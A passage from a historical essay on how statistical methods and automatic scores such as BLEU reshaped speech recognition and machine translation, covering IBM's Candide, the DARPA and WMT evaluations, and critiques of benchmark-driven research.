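In the first pair, "la" could have come from "the" or "house". Both are equally probable so far, so the program credits half of "la" to each, and splits "chambre" the same way. It also splits each French word in the second pair equally between "the" and "law". "The" now has half of "la" from each pair, half of "chambre" and half of "loi", a total of 2. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of 1/2 for "la" and 1/4 each for "chambre" and "loi". "House" has half of "la" and half of "chambre", so each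 gets a probability of 1/2.

After the first round, "house" is twice as likely as "the" to produce "chambre", so in the second round the program credits 2/3 of "chambre" to "house" and 1/3 to "the".

| English word | French word | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | la | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| the | chambre | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| the | loi | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
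| house | la | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| house | chambre | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| house | loi | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

With more rounds, the probability of "la" given "the" approaches 1, as does that of "chambre" given "house". The only evidence is that "la" appears wherever "the" does, while "chambre" and "loi" each appear once. As "la" is increasingly attributed to "the", "chambre" becomes the more likely translation of "house".

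The same procedure worked on real text. Brown and colleagues used 40,000 sentence pairs and the 9,000 most common words in each language, which meant estimating about 81 million numbers, and again started from equal probabilities. In the resulting estimates, "the" most often becomes "le" (0.61) or "la" (0.18), and "not" usually produces two French words, "ne" and "pas". "Hear" becomes "bravo" with a probability of 0.992, which was right for the Hansards but would have been useless almost anywhere else. English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!", and the estimates reflected that two "hears" usually become one "bravo".

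Model 2 extends Model 1 with probabilities for where in the sentence a translated word goes. Model 3 adds fertility, the number of French words an English word produces, so "not" can produce two and "does" none. Model 4 lets a word's movement depend on its class, and Model 5 assigns no probability to impossible arrangements, such as two words in the same place.

IBM trained the models in order, starting each from the results of the one before. This addressed a weakness of EM, which can converge to a mediocre solution close to its starting guesses. Berger and colleagues explain that Model 1's special form guarantees the best solution, so its results are a sensible starting point for the later models. Training the 1994 version of Candide used 2.2 million sentence pairs and took about 3,600 hours of processor time, or ten days on fifteen workstations.

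### "The crude force of computers"

The group sent its first results to Coling 1988, the main international conference on computational linguistics. Jelinek kept the review, dated 1 March 1988. The anonymous reviewer agreed that the mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed a statistical approach in 1949, but wrote that by 1950 everyone had recognized it as mistaken. The reviewer added that "the crude force of computers is not science" and judged the paper outside the conference's scope.

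*A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988), which Jelinek and Mercer co-wrote, appears in the proceedings of the same Budapest conference, although Jelinek called the review a rejection and people often retell the story that way. Perhaps the organizers overruled the reviewer, or the group revised the paper. Either way, the review is good evidence that one expert held the method in contempt, but it does little to show that the field shut it out.

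In 1990, Brown and colleagues wrote that they thought researchers had given up Weaver's idea because computers were too weak and too little text was machine-readable, not because of the theoretical objections raised at the time. Computers had since become about 100,000 times faster.

Their own results were modest. They limited the English vocabulary to 1,000 words and the French to 1,700, and translated 73 new sentences from the Hansards. Four matched the official translation exactly, 18 gave the same meaning in other words, and 13 were legitimate translations with a different meaning. The researchers scored the output themselves and, rather generously, counted all three groups as acceptable, for a total of 48%. Correcting the 51 sentences that did not give the official meaning, including those 13, took 776 keystrokes, while typing all the official translations from scratch would have taken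 1,916. The researchers conceded that the task was very simple. They expected their next language model, based on trigrams, to lower its perplexity from 78 to about 9.

As in speech recognition, the group later put some linguistics back. By 1994 Candide reduced French verbs to their infinitives plus a tense marker, so that evidence about "parle" also helped with "parlent". It translated names and numbers by rule. It also rearranged English before training to look more like French, turning "my aunt's pen" into something like "pen 's my aunt" to match the order of "le stylo de ma tante". In the group's own tests on short Hansard sentences, Candide translated 45 out of 100 correctly in 1992 and 62 in 1993.

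### The trouble with a reference translation

A speech recognizer has one right answer, the words the person said, but a sentence usually has many correct translations. One of the 73 test sentences was "C'est pourtant très simple." The official translation was "Yet it is very simple", and IBM's program produced "It is still very simple", which is just as good. Compared with the five words of the official version, it has one missing word and one extra word, a word error rate of 40%. "Yet it is not simple" has only one wrong word and would score 20%, although it says the opposite of what the speaker meant.

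DARPA had to find another measure when it began funding machine translation in 1991. Its speech contractors had all processed the same recordings, but its three translation projects each started from a different language. Candide used statistics to translate French. Pangloss, built by three universities, translated Spanish with hand-built knowledge of language and the world. Lingstat, from the Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, combined statistics with linguistic rules to translate Japanese. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, considered the programme unique because its systems differed so radically in language, theory and intended use.

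The first evaluation, in 1992, tried to get round this by using English newspaper articles about mergers and acquisitions. Professional translators translated the articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, the systems translated them back, and English speakers answered multiple-choice questions about the results. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) explain in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* that the organizers dropped this method because a bad score could have been caused by either the system or the professional translation, and there was no way to tell which.

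The organizers also asked panels of professional translators to grade the output as if a person had written it, using a scale based on the US government's. Few experts could spare a week, and those who came found it hard to agree. The machine errors were so numerous and odd that the organizers had to alter the scale.

From 1993 they used ordinary English speakers who didn't need to know the original language. For adequacy, a judge read a professional translation divided into fragments and rated from 1 to 5 how much of each fragment's meaning appeared in the machine's version. For fluency, the judge saw only the machine's version and rated each sentence from 1 to 5 as English. The judges also took a comprehension test, now on texts that had started out in the foreign language. In January 1994 the organizers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1:

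score = average of (rating − 1) / (5 − 1)

### Candide against Systran

Systran was a commercial rule-based system that, as Berger and colleagues noted, some people considered the best in the world. They reported these scores for French, including a version of Candide in which a person worked from the machine's draft with a dictionary and an editing program:

| | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
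|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Candide, fully automatic | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| Candide with a human translator | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.837 | 0.850 |
| Human translator alone | – | 0.833 | – | 0.840 |

Candide's English was better than Systran's, but its translations conveyed less of the original meaning. This fits its design, since its language model was built from a great deal of English and its translation model was still crude. Readers also understood less from Candide's translations. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) gives 1993 comprehension scores of 0.813 for Systran and 0.729 for Candide.

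The human-assisted version did much better than either machine, and in 1993 translators who used it needed 62.5% of the time they took on their own, with no loss of quality. A customer might have cared most about that result, but DARPA stopped measuring it after January 1994. White and colleagues wanted to measure the translation engine by itself, but the "novice" translators varied too much in skill, and a fast editing program could make a poor engine look good.

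In January 1994, thirteen commercial and institutional systems joined the test. Thirty judges each spent a day on it and made an average of 769 judgments. Candide came close to the best French system, XLT, on fluency (0.524 against 0.554) but was well behind on adequacy (0.638 against 0.786). On comprehension it now beat Systran, which had dropped to 0.684, the lowest score of any French system. Yet White and colleagues say Systran had improved on all three measures since 1993. Unless one of the published figures is wrong, the questions must have been harder. Each system's comprehension score was also based on only 120 answers.

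Human judges were inconsistent in other ways. Young judges left more questions unanswered until the organizers made them take breaks. In the last round, which began in August 1994, the systems got lower marks for fluency. The organizers had mixed in some of January's translations, and these also got lower marks than before. White (1995), in *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation*, concluded that the systems had improved and the judges had become stricter.

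By then Candide was comparable to the mature commercial systems. White thought the clearest lesson of the four rounds was that the systems with the most "training" did best, whether this meant statistics from millions of sentences or a dictionary people had extended for years. He asked how much of a high score came from the method and how much from accumulated knowledge, and suggested giving every system the same texts to prepare with. Without a similar control, supporters of rules and supporters of statistics could still disagree about whether Systran's adequacy came from its rules or from the years of work put into it.

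Evaluating translation also took a lot of human labor. In the August round, each system needed about 5,400 human judgments. Speech researchers of the time could test a change overnight, but translation researchers weren't going to assemble a group of judges just to find out whether a new smoothing method had helped.

### A score without judges

The cheap substitute also came from IBM, where Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu developed a measure called BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". *N-Gram Matching Metrics*, an online bibliography, dates their first report on it to 17 September 2001. They published the work at a conference the following year.

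BLEU compares a system's output with one or more human reference translations by counting shared n-grams, which are sequences of n words. The precision p1 is the share of the output's single words that also occur in a reference, p2 is the share of its two-word sequences, and so on, usually up to four. The counts are "clipped", meaning that an n-gram earns credit no more often than it occurs in any one reference. The score is then

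BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

where BP is the brevity penalty. If the output is c words long and the reference r words, BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. With several references, r is the length of the one closest to the output.

The Hansard sentence shows what each part does. The reference is "Yet it is very simple". Because the sentence is so short, this example uses only p1 and p2, and takes the square root of their product:

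| Output | p1 | p2 | BP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is still very simple | 4/5 | 2/4 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Yet it is not simple | 4/5 | 2/4 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Very simple | 2/2 | 1/1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Very very very very very | 1/5 | 0/4 | 1 | 0 |

Without clipping, the last line would have a perfect p1, because "very" is in the reference. Without the brevity penalty, the two-word answer would beat everything else. But the good translation and the one that reverses the meaning get the same score. Counting three-word sequences would put the reversed translation ahead, because its "yet it is" matches the reference and no three-word sequence in the good translation does.

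BLEU deals with this by using several references, which gives a good translation more chances to match. If "It is still very simple" had been a second reference, the first output would have scored 1. BLEU also scores a whole test set instead of individual sentences, so some of the accidents cancel out.

The evidence that this was enough came from comparisons with human judgments, which *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) summarized before criticizing it. In the original IBM study, BLEU's ranking of five Chinese-to-English systems agreed well with human judgments, and BLEU scores also distinguished human translations from machine ones. Later tests found similar agreement in many cases. Five systems is a small sample, but the score took almost no effort to compute, and research groups adopted it quickly.

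### NIST's tests, and the year rules disappeared from the table

NIST, which ran DARPA's speech tests, began annual translation evaluations in 2001 under DARPA's TIDES programme. The systems translated Arabic and Chinese into English. NIST scored them with BLEU and also had people rate adequacy and fluency, so it could compare the two.

BLEU gave translation researchers an automatic score like the one speech researchers had had since the late 1980s, and they used it in the same way, to test small changes as they made them. From 2003, many also let a program adjust a system's settings to maximize its BLEU score on practice data.

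The models had also changed. Brown and colleagues had complained in 1990 that their program produced "aller" from "go" and nothing from "to", when "to go" works as a unit. Phrase-based systems fixed this by translating short sequences of words together, and by 2005 they had become the dominant approach. Callison-Burch and colleagues examined seven entries in that year's Arabic evaluation, and the six fully automatic ones were all phrase-based statistical systems trained on the same translated text.

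Statistical systems led NIST's Arabic test by 2005 at the latest. But none of the seven entries was rule-based, so the results can't show by how much the statistical systems would have beaten rule-based ones, or whether they would have done so in every respect.

### What BLEU did to Systran

Callison-Burch and colleagues doubted that BLEU could have scored such a contest fairly. One of the seven Arabic entries in 2005 ranked first with the human judges but sixth by BLEU. Across all seven, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in the judges' adequacy scores and almost none of the variation in their fluency scores. When the researchers left out that entry, the figures rose to 87% and 74%.

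In one reference translation, Iran's foreign minister "would boycott" a conference because Jordan's king had accused Iran of "meddling". The translation that human judges preferred used "will not attend" and "interfering". They gave it fours and fives, but BLEU gives no credit for synonyms that aren't in a reference. Another translation garbled the sentence and left out the boycott, but had about as many matching n-grams.

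One objection is that this entry wasn't really machine translation, because English speakers had chosen among the program's suggestions and edited the result. Callison-Burch had also written the official description of the entry, so he was not a disinterested critic. If BLEU fails only when people help with the translation, researchers comparing ordinary systems have little to worry about.

The team therefore ran a second experiment with fully automatic systems. It trained a statistical system on the French and English proceedings of the European Parliament, about 14 to 15 million words in each language. It then trained others on smaller portions and picked one trained on 1/64 of the text because its BLEU score was slightly above Systran's. Three judges rated how Systran and both statistical systems translated 300 sentences. They rated Systran much higher than its BLEU score implied.

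This is stronger evidence, though it comes from a single language pair and only three judges. The test sentences came from the same parliamentary collection as the training text, so the statistical systems could have learned the stock phrases that the references were likely to contain. Systran used its own dictionary, and BLEU credits only the wording in the reference, even when a reader would accept either.

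Callison-Burch and colleagues also calculated how many ways a translation could be rearranged without lowering its BLEU score. BLEU checks word order only within matching n-grams, so the rest of the order can change as long as those n-grams stay intact. One 18-word translation about a prisoner boarding a plane to Miami had at least 40,320 rearrangements that would score the same, including one that began "which will he was, when taken". Real systems rarely produce such scrambled sentences because their language models prevent it, but the calculation shows that a higher BLEU score doesn't guarantee a better translation.

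They still thought BLEU suitable for tracking changes to one system, comparing systems of the same kind and tuning settings, but not for comparing systems that work in radically different ways, such as rule-based and statistical ones. By then most groups were doing only the first three, since nearly all of them were building the same kind of system.

Other evaluations kept human judges alongside BLEU. Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, describe a shared task for 14 teams, covering translation from French, German and Spanish into English and from English into each of them. They scored the translations with BLEU and also had people rate fluency and adequacy. The annual workshop that hosted the task grew into the Conference on Machine Translation, which still uses the workshop's initials, WMT.

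### Scoring translation in 2025 and 2026

WMT's main ranking still depends on human judgment. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, evaluated 60 systems, 36 from participants and the rest large language models and popular online services. Professional annotators judged translations for half of the 30 language pairs. For most of these pairs, they marked the passages containing errors and then gave an overall score. For two pairs, they used a more detailed scheme that also classifies each error. The systems had to translate whole documents, and the organizers chose difficult texts because, in the words of the paper's subtitle, it was "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets".

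The organizers had also released an early ranking based on automatic metrics, but warned that it was likely to overrate systems that use similar metrics to choose among many candidate translations. Researchers had created a milder form of the same problem in the 2000s by tuning their systems to BLEU.

In 2026 the conference changed the human evaluation again, telling participants that judges would compare systems' translations with one another (WMT, 2026). The judges would evaluate every system, but with progressively fewer samples from the weaker ones. Each text came with instructions, and failing to follow them counted as an error. This made the task even less suited to scoring by n-gram matching.

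WMT now runs a separate contest for automatic metrics. Each metric predicts a quality score for every passage, and WMT ranks the metrics by how closely their predictions agree with human scores. Some language pairs have no reference translation. For the others, the reference is machine output that a person has edited or that a program has selected and checked.

The translation systems also contain automatic judges. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had large language models write a series of candidate translations and then compare every pair to pick the best. On the previous year's test data, this worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately. Such a judge is practical to use on every sentence, as BLEU was, but WMT's organizers still have people check the result.

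### Reading the dates

In both speech recognition and translation, a published statistical method was not widely adopted for more than ten years, then spread within about four years of a score that researchers could compute for themselves. IBM and James Baker had worked out statistical speech recognition by the mid-1970s, DARPA's common tests began in 1987, and most of its contractors had switched by 1989. For translation, the method dates from 1988 and the cheap score from 2001, and statistical systems dominated from 2005 or a little earlier.

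Translation may have taken longer partly because it was harder to score. DARPA provided money, a shared measure and regular tests in the evaluations of 1992–94, but the field still did not generally switch to statistics. Researchers may have lacked a score practical enough for everyday use. But Candide was also behind Systran on adequacy in 1993, so it was reasonable for researchers who read those results to stay with rules.

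Much else changed between 1994 and 2005. A single training run of Candide had taken ten days on fifteen workstations, and faster machines let many more groups run such experiments more often. Phrase-based models were better than IBM's word-based ones. Mercer and Peter Brown had also left IBM in 1993 for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies.

The effect of growing data is harder to assess. A shortage of text can't fully explain the delay for French and English, since IBM already had about 100 million words of English Hansards in 1990, some seven times as much as Callison-Burch's team used in 2006. IBM's first experiments trained the translation model on only about 1% of its sentence pairs, so the limit at that stage was more likely computing power than text. Still, the amount of text mattered a great deal. When Callison-Burch's team removed all but 1/64 of its training data, the statistical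 system lost nearly all of its lead over Systran, even on a score that favoured the statistical system.

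## What and whom did the scores push aside?

By 2005 rule-based systems were no longer central to speech recognition or translation. People in the field often sum up the change with a joke attributed to Jelinek, that his recognizer improved every time he fired a linguist. The joke exaggerates what happened to the linguists by implying that the scores showed their whole profession to be useless. Some of the researchers who fought hardest for statistics later complained about other things the field had lost.

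### The linguist Jelinek fired

Sources differ on the exact wording of Jelinek's remark about firing linguists. In a common version, the performance of the recognizer goes up "Every time I fire a linguist". This version appears in a reader's comment under Liberman's blog post *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (myl, 2010). A copy of an old encyclopedia article on the website Knowledge (XXG) has "Every time we fire a phonetician/linguist" and dates the remark to a 1985 workshop on speech recognition.

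Jelinek seems to have dated the remark to 1988. Cox (2010), in *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, told a linguistics mailing list that Jelinek's 2004 lecture on the subject appears to give one of his own 1988 papers as the source, though Cox did not know whether it was ever published. Jelinek had written that paper, on how to judge the quality of a grammar, for a workshop in Wayne, Pennsylvania. Palmer and Finin (1990), in *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, date the meeting to 7–9 December 1988 and confirm that Jelinek spoke there about testing parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. He may have made the remark on both occasions, since people repeat successful jokes.

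Steve Young, a speech researcher at Cambridge, told a longer version, which he introduced with "the story goes". In it, one of Jelinek's linguists resigned, Jelinek replaced him with an engineer, and the system improved. Jelinek then encouraged a second linguist to leave, and it improved again. Jelinek's own history of the group is tamer. In it, he wrote that the three linguists IBM had lent to the group returned to their original department at about the time the group hired James and Janet Baker, in the mid-1970s.

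In his 2004 lecture "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists", published in 2005, Jelinek said he had long hoped the remark was apocryphal, but accepted that he had said something like it. He denied that his group had been hostile to linguistics, and said it had struggled to make linguistic knowledge useful inside a statistical system.

Jelinek had a reputation to defend, but his group had bought parsed sentences from the University of Lancaster in the hope of improving on trigrams, which supports his claim. Liberman adds that Jelinek's favourite adjective for trigrams and similar models was "moronic". Liberman took the word as a sincere challenge to do better, from someone who had found it hard to do provably better.

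For the Lancaster contract, Jelinek wanted a large collection of parsed sentences, if necessary at some expense of quality, and he thought intelligent native speakers should do the marking rather than linguistic experts. Two linguists there, Geoffrey Leech and Geoffrey Sampson, had already directed the building of a smaller collection. By Jelinek's account, Lancaster housewives marked the new one under the direction of a high school drop-out. He expected their mistakes to cancel out. Random mistakes would, more or less, but if all the annotators misunderstood a construction in the same way, the program would learn the misunderstanding. IBM still depended on linguists for the categories, but it no longer needed one to decide each case.

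### Rules, leaders and the goal of understanding

The claim that linguists lost can mean that hand-written rules stopped being the core of the systems, that linguists stopped leading projects, or that researchers gave up trying to make machines understand language. These are separate claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Rules clearly lost their place in both speech recognition and translation. Linguistic categories survived better, as in SRI's pronunciations and Candide's verb forms, although the programs took their probabilities from data.

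Few linguists had led the speech projects of the 1970s, so they had fewer leadership positions to lose. Jelinek remembered Peter Ladefoged, Victoria Fromkin, John Ohala and others as consultants to DARPA's first programme, while computer scientists such as Newell and Reddy ran the work at Carnegie Mellon. In the statistical period, some linguists took on a new role as suppliers of data. Jelinek recalled visiting DARPA in 1987 to ask for a large American collection of text, and then asking colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania whether they could host it. This became the Linguistic Data Consortium, which the linguist Liberman founded.

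McLemore presented work on pronunciation dictionaries at DARPA meetings in the early 1990s. In a comment on Liberman's post, she recalled that Jelinek once challenged her new data on Mandarin dialects. He found it hard to believe that she and her staff knew more than centuries of Chinese scholars. She enjoyed answering back, and remembered him as "endearingly straightforward and willing to engage".

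Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds programs to handle text and speech, for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). One described colleagues from linguistics departments who had left because the focus on machine learning alienated them. This recollection is second-hand and doesn't indicate how many left.

Researchers redefined understanding so that they could score it, which makes what happened to it harder to describe. About 50 people at the 1988 workshop in Wayne discussed how to test programs that process language. They distinguished black-box evaluation, which checks only whether a given input produces the right output, from glass-box evaluation, which examines how the program produces it. Black-box tests required a right answer. Participants could agree on one for a database query, or for a form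 that a program fills in after reading a message, but not on how to write down the meaning of a sentence in general. Palmer and Finin report that participants thought programs for understanding text or dialogue more broadly were too immature to test this way.

Form-filling tests went ahead in June 1989, when several groups ran their systems on messages from one subject area after developing them on 100 sample messages. Palmer and Finin concluded from the results that a system that could handle only 60% of the linguistic phenomena, but coped well with partial input, could outscore one that handled 80% under ideal conditions.

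Suppose each message contains five constructions, and each supplies one entry on the form. The first system understands each construction with a probability of 0.6 and skips the rest, so on average it fills in 60% of the entries. The second understands each with a probability of 0.8 but gives up on the whole message if it fails on one. It gets through all five with a probability of 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so on average it fills in only about 33% of the entries. A customer would prefer the first system, and Palmer and Finin thought the scoring entirely appropriate for systems ready for users. But a linguist who had spent years extending the second system's grammar would have got little credit for it.

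DARPA's evaluations still covered meaning, since the flight-information task also checked whether a system returned the right flights. But this kind of test gave much less support to the idea that a machine should have a general representation of what a sentence means, usable for any purpose. Researchers could not judge the quality of that representation from a score for the final answer.

Syntax was easier to agree on. Palmer and Finin credit Jelinek with many of the guidelines for the Treebank, a collection of parsed English that Mitchell Marcus was building at Pennsylvania with money from DARPA, the Air Force and General Electric. The workshop associated with the most famous insult to linguists thus helped to produce a test for grammatical analysis. The Treebank's annotators marked, for example, whether "with a telescope" belongs to "saw" or to "the man" in "saw the man with a telescope".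 A researcher could then calculate the percentage of a parser's answers that matched theirs.

### People who changed sides

None of the papers at the 1983 Conference on Applied Natural Language Processing used published data or a formal metric, but nearly all the papers at the 2010 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) did. Church and Hestness place most of the change in the 1990s, when evaluation sections went from unusual to standard. These observations concern how researchers tested their work, not what they studied or whether they used grammar, since a paper about a hand-written grammar can also report a score.

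Several researchers who switched to statistical methods have described the change. *Remembering Fred Jelinek* (Chelba, 2010) collects tributes from colleagues at Google. One of them, Bob Moore, first heard Jelinek speak in 1984, at a workshop sponsored by IBM. Moore understood little except the idea of predicting a word from the few before it. He was so used to formal grammars that he was sure the approach "could not possibly be useful". About five years later he began meeting Jelinek regularly at DARPA and ACL events. He gradually changed his mind, and statistical methods came to dominate his own research.

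Fernando Pereira, who later used a calculation to answer Chomsky's "colorless green ideas" example, had begun exploring statistical methods before he met Jelinek but was not fully convinced by them. At AT&T he helped develop a way of representing the parts of a recognizer as networks that a program can combine. This time Jelinek was the sceptic, and the two argued in public. Jelinek became a strong supporter after a summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University, where researchers used the software in successful experiments. Pereira later thought Jelinek had been right to wait for the results.

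Eugene Charniak, who worked on language and AI, was blunter. When he accepted a lifetime achievement award from the ACL, he showed a timeline of his career with an "S" in the middle, for statistics, and said he would talk only about the second half because the first was just BS. Church and Hestness note that the joke is missing from the published version.

In all these accounts, results and repeated contact with rivals persuaded people, and DARPA's workshops provided both. But the accounts come from tributes and award speeches by people who prospered after changing their minds. Researchers who kept working on grammars and lost their funding, or who left the field, had fewer occasions to tell their side.

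### Methods that start out worse

In 1996 the speech researchers Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan published a provocatively titled paper, *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*. They argued that a really new method usually scores worse than an established one, because laboratories have spent years tuning the established one. If researchers must show a lower error rate at every round, they will make small, safe changes to what they already have.

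Suppose the standard recognizer gets 10% of the words wrong and improves by half a percentage point a year. A new method starts at 15% and would improve by two points a year if people worked on it. The new method overtakes the old one after three years and four months. Until then it loses every test, and a sponsor who judges projects once a year has three chances to cancel it.

Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed believed that scoring had pushed some ideas aside. They remembered DARPA's earlier funding as "patient money" that came without required deliverables. One contrasted this with the years after Anthony Tether became director in 2001, when the agency wanted to see metrics every year. Critics of the change said that ideas went unfunded if they did not score well immediately. Their main example was neural networks, which receded until 2011. Others disagreed sharply,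 saying that comparing results had brought people together to exchange ideas and had helped the field give up techniques that researchers admired for their "elegance" but that performed worse.

The usual reply to Bourlard and his colleagues is that neural networks eventually won on the same tests. Microsoft's 2011 recognizer kept the hidden Markov model and combined it with a neural network, as Bourlard and Morgan had been doing since around 1990. Once the method was good enough, its supporters could use the existing scores to convince everyone else quickly.

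The return of neural networks is good evidence that the tests were not permanently closed to new ideas, but weaker evidence that they didn't delay them. Fifteen years passed between the 1996 paper and Microsoft's result. Computers became much faster in that time and training data grew, so neural networks might have had to wait anyway, and nobody can say how much of the delay scoring caused. Another promising method may also have lost its funding in 1996 and, because nobody returned to it, never had a later success that would reveal the loss.

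The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson raised a different objection in 2024, arguing that benchmarking, or organizing research around shared tests and scores, had helped turn AI into a monoculture built on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Their main example is the later success of neural networks, so that success does not answer their objection. One researcher in the 2023 interviews described the same pattern, saying that it is reasonable for more people to investigate a promising technique, but "everybody collapses on this one approach" and abandons everything else. Another said that a paper trying to break with the prevailing approach gets bad reviews, "and that's fatal these days".

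Gururaja and colleagues also found some reason to expect the field to correct itself. Their interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an important paper, many researchers apply the new method to one task after another and collect the easy gains. When scores stop improving, such papers become harder to publish, and more people study the method's faults or look for a replacement.

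But several of them thought the deep learning cycle had narrowed the field more than earlier ones had. They also disagreed about whether building ever larger models counted as exploration. The researchers chose participants partly by asking earlier ones to recommend others, so the interviews are better evidence of what experienced people worry about than of how many share the worry. A monoculture does little harm while its one method keeps improving, as deep learning has so far, but it could do a great deal if the improvement stopped.

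### Numbers without insight

Church helped start the statistical revival and came to think it had succeeded too well. In 1993 he and others set up a small workshop on very large collections of text. He wrote in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* that all they wanted at the time was "a seat at the table". The workshop grew into one of the field's main conferences. He concluded that they had made room for their own interests and left little for anything else.

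Church described the field's history as a pendulum that swings between data and theory about every 20 years. Researchers in the 1950s preferred to learn from data, those in the 1970s preferred theory, and those in the 1990s returned to data. Each generation rebelled against its teachers. He predicted that theory would return in the 2010s, but neural networks moved the field further towards data. Church and Hestness admit that the prediction was wrong and describe it as more of a plea for inclusiveness.

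The plea had a practical basis. Church's generation had collected the facts about language that short sequences of words can capture. Their students would need some linguistics to deal with the rest, such as the connections between distant words that Chomsky had pointed out. In 2019 Church and Hestness still thought it unclear whether neural networks could handle such connections. Language models now write and translate whole documents, so this part of the argument is much less convincing now.

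The complaint about insight has held up better. In 2017 Church wrote that the literature was becoming "a giant leaderboard", where publication depended on little besides numbers. Reviewers no longer expected authors to explain why a method worked. One researcher interviewed in 2023 said that a typical paper's immediate goal had to be another 2% and the bold type that marks the best result in a table.

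Part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, shows how a score can slow research even on the task it measures. Two people labelling the same text disagree on some words, and programs eventually agreed with the human labels about as often as people agreed with each other. At that point the automatic score, like the word error rate, could not separate differences of opinion from blunders, and Church and Hestness believe this held back progress on tagging for decades. Sending only the disputed words to human judges could have fixed this, but tagging had too little commercial value for anyone to pay for it.

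Church and Hestness remember how reviewing worked before the scores and do not want to go back. Reviewers for the ACL gave high marks to papers from their own school of thought and low marks to others. By contrast, researchers in information retrieval, who build search systems, had used shared tests since the 1960s, and their reviewers rewarded good results from any school. In this respect, the scores pushed aside the authority of prominent people, which few researchers say they miss.

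Funding had also encouraged research groups to promise more in each proposal than in the last, and to declare the old problems solved at the end of each grant. When Church was preparing a paper on part-of-speech tagging in 1988, people told him that tagging and all of syntax were already solved. He was frightened to present such a modest topic to an audience working on harder ones. He recalled that the audience liked it because the program actually worked and could stand up to a credible test. He thought everyone had known about the false claims of success without saying so.

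Liberman's reply is more hopeful. He thought engineering might now help scientists understand language, whereas Pierce had assumed that engineers would have to wait for that understanding. In Liberman's view, programs built to reduce error rates could search enormous collections of speech and text for patterns no one had been able to see, and he compared these programs to the microscope and the telescope. He hoped linguists would use the tools this way, but engineers would still not have to explain their own results.

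Church and Hestness ask for two standards from psychology, reliability and validity. A reliable measure gives similar results when repeated, and a valid one measures what people take it to measure. They also warn that a field that produces only scores could provoke the same reaction as the data-driven work of the 1950s. They think Chomsky and Marvin Minsky, the AI researcher, succeeded in rebelling against that work largely because people had tired of its burdensome methods and lack of insight.

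### From the test to the user

Jack Godfrey, who helped create the Switchboard collection, noticed that systems did much better in academic contests than on the tasks that government and industry sponsors cared about. Church and Hestness call this "Godfrey's gap". They cite a personal communication from him and give no figures, but their explanation is convincing. Researchers usually divide one collection of recordings into training and test data, so the test data resembles the training data, whereas users bring new topics, slang and microphones. Church and Hestness compare researchers to students who want to know what will be on the exam so they don't have to master the subject.

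DARPA's evaluators had seen the problem, but no laboratory took their optional test on an unfamiliar newspaper. Funding agencies later tried to reduce the gap with tests on languages they announced at short notice and languages with very little training data.

Church and Hestness recommend a remedy from the computer industry. Since the late 1980s, the organization SPEC has had manufacturers run a wide range of programs and report how much faster each one runs than on a reference machine. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios. A machine that is eight times as fast on one program and no faster on two others scores the cube root of 8 × 1 × 1, which is 2, the same as a machine that is twice as fast on all three. An ordinary average would give the first machine 3.3 and the second 2. Using the geometric mean discourages manufacturers from excelling at one test and neglecting the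 rest.

But a wider range of tests does not help people whose speech is missing from all of them. The 1971 plan for DARPA's first programme specified cooperative speakers of General American English, which was a sensible way to begin but left out many Americans. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black speakers of African American English and white speakers from California. The average word error rate was about 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers.

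*Language technology practitioners as language managers* (Markl and McNulty, 2022) reviews this result and others like it. Koenecke's team traced the difference to pronunciation. Another study found that Google's recognizer also had trouble with African American grammar, such as "I be in my office", which means the speaker is usually there. Mozilla's DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer trained on volunteers' recordings, was significantly worse for African American English too. Earlier studies found higher error rates for Scottish and Southern US speakers, and other researchers reported poor results for deaf people and for people with dysarthria, which affects control of the speech muscles. Some of these people have the most to gain from controlling a device by voice.

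A single average gives developers little reason to correct this. Suppose Black speakers supply 10% of the words in a test and white speakers the rest, with the error rates Koenecke's team found. The overall rate is 0.9 × 19 + 0.1 × 35, or 20.6%. If a company halves the errors for Black speakers, the overall rate falls to about 18.9%. Removing a tenth of the errors for white speakers, which is probably much easier, would lower it by almost exactly the same amount. For this reason Markl and McNulty argue that developers need balanced amounts of data from different groups, not just data that represent the population or a company's existing customers.

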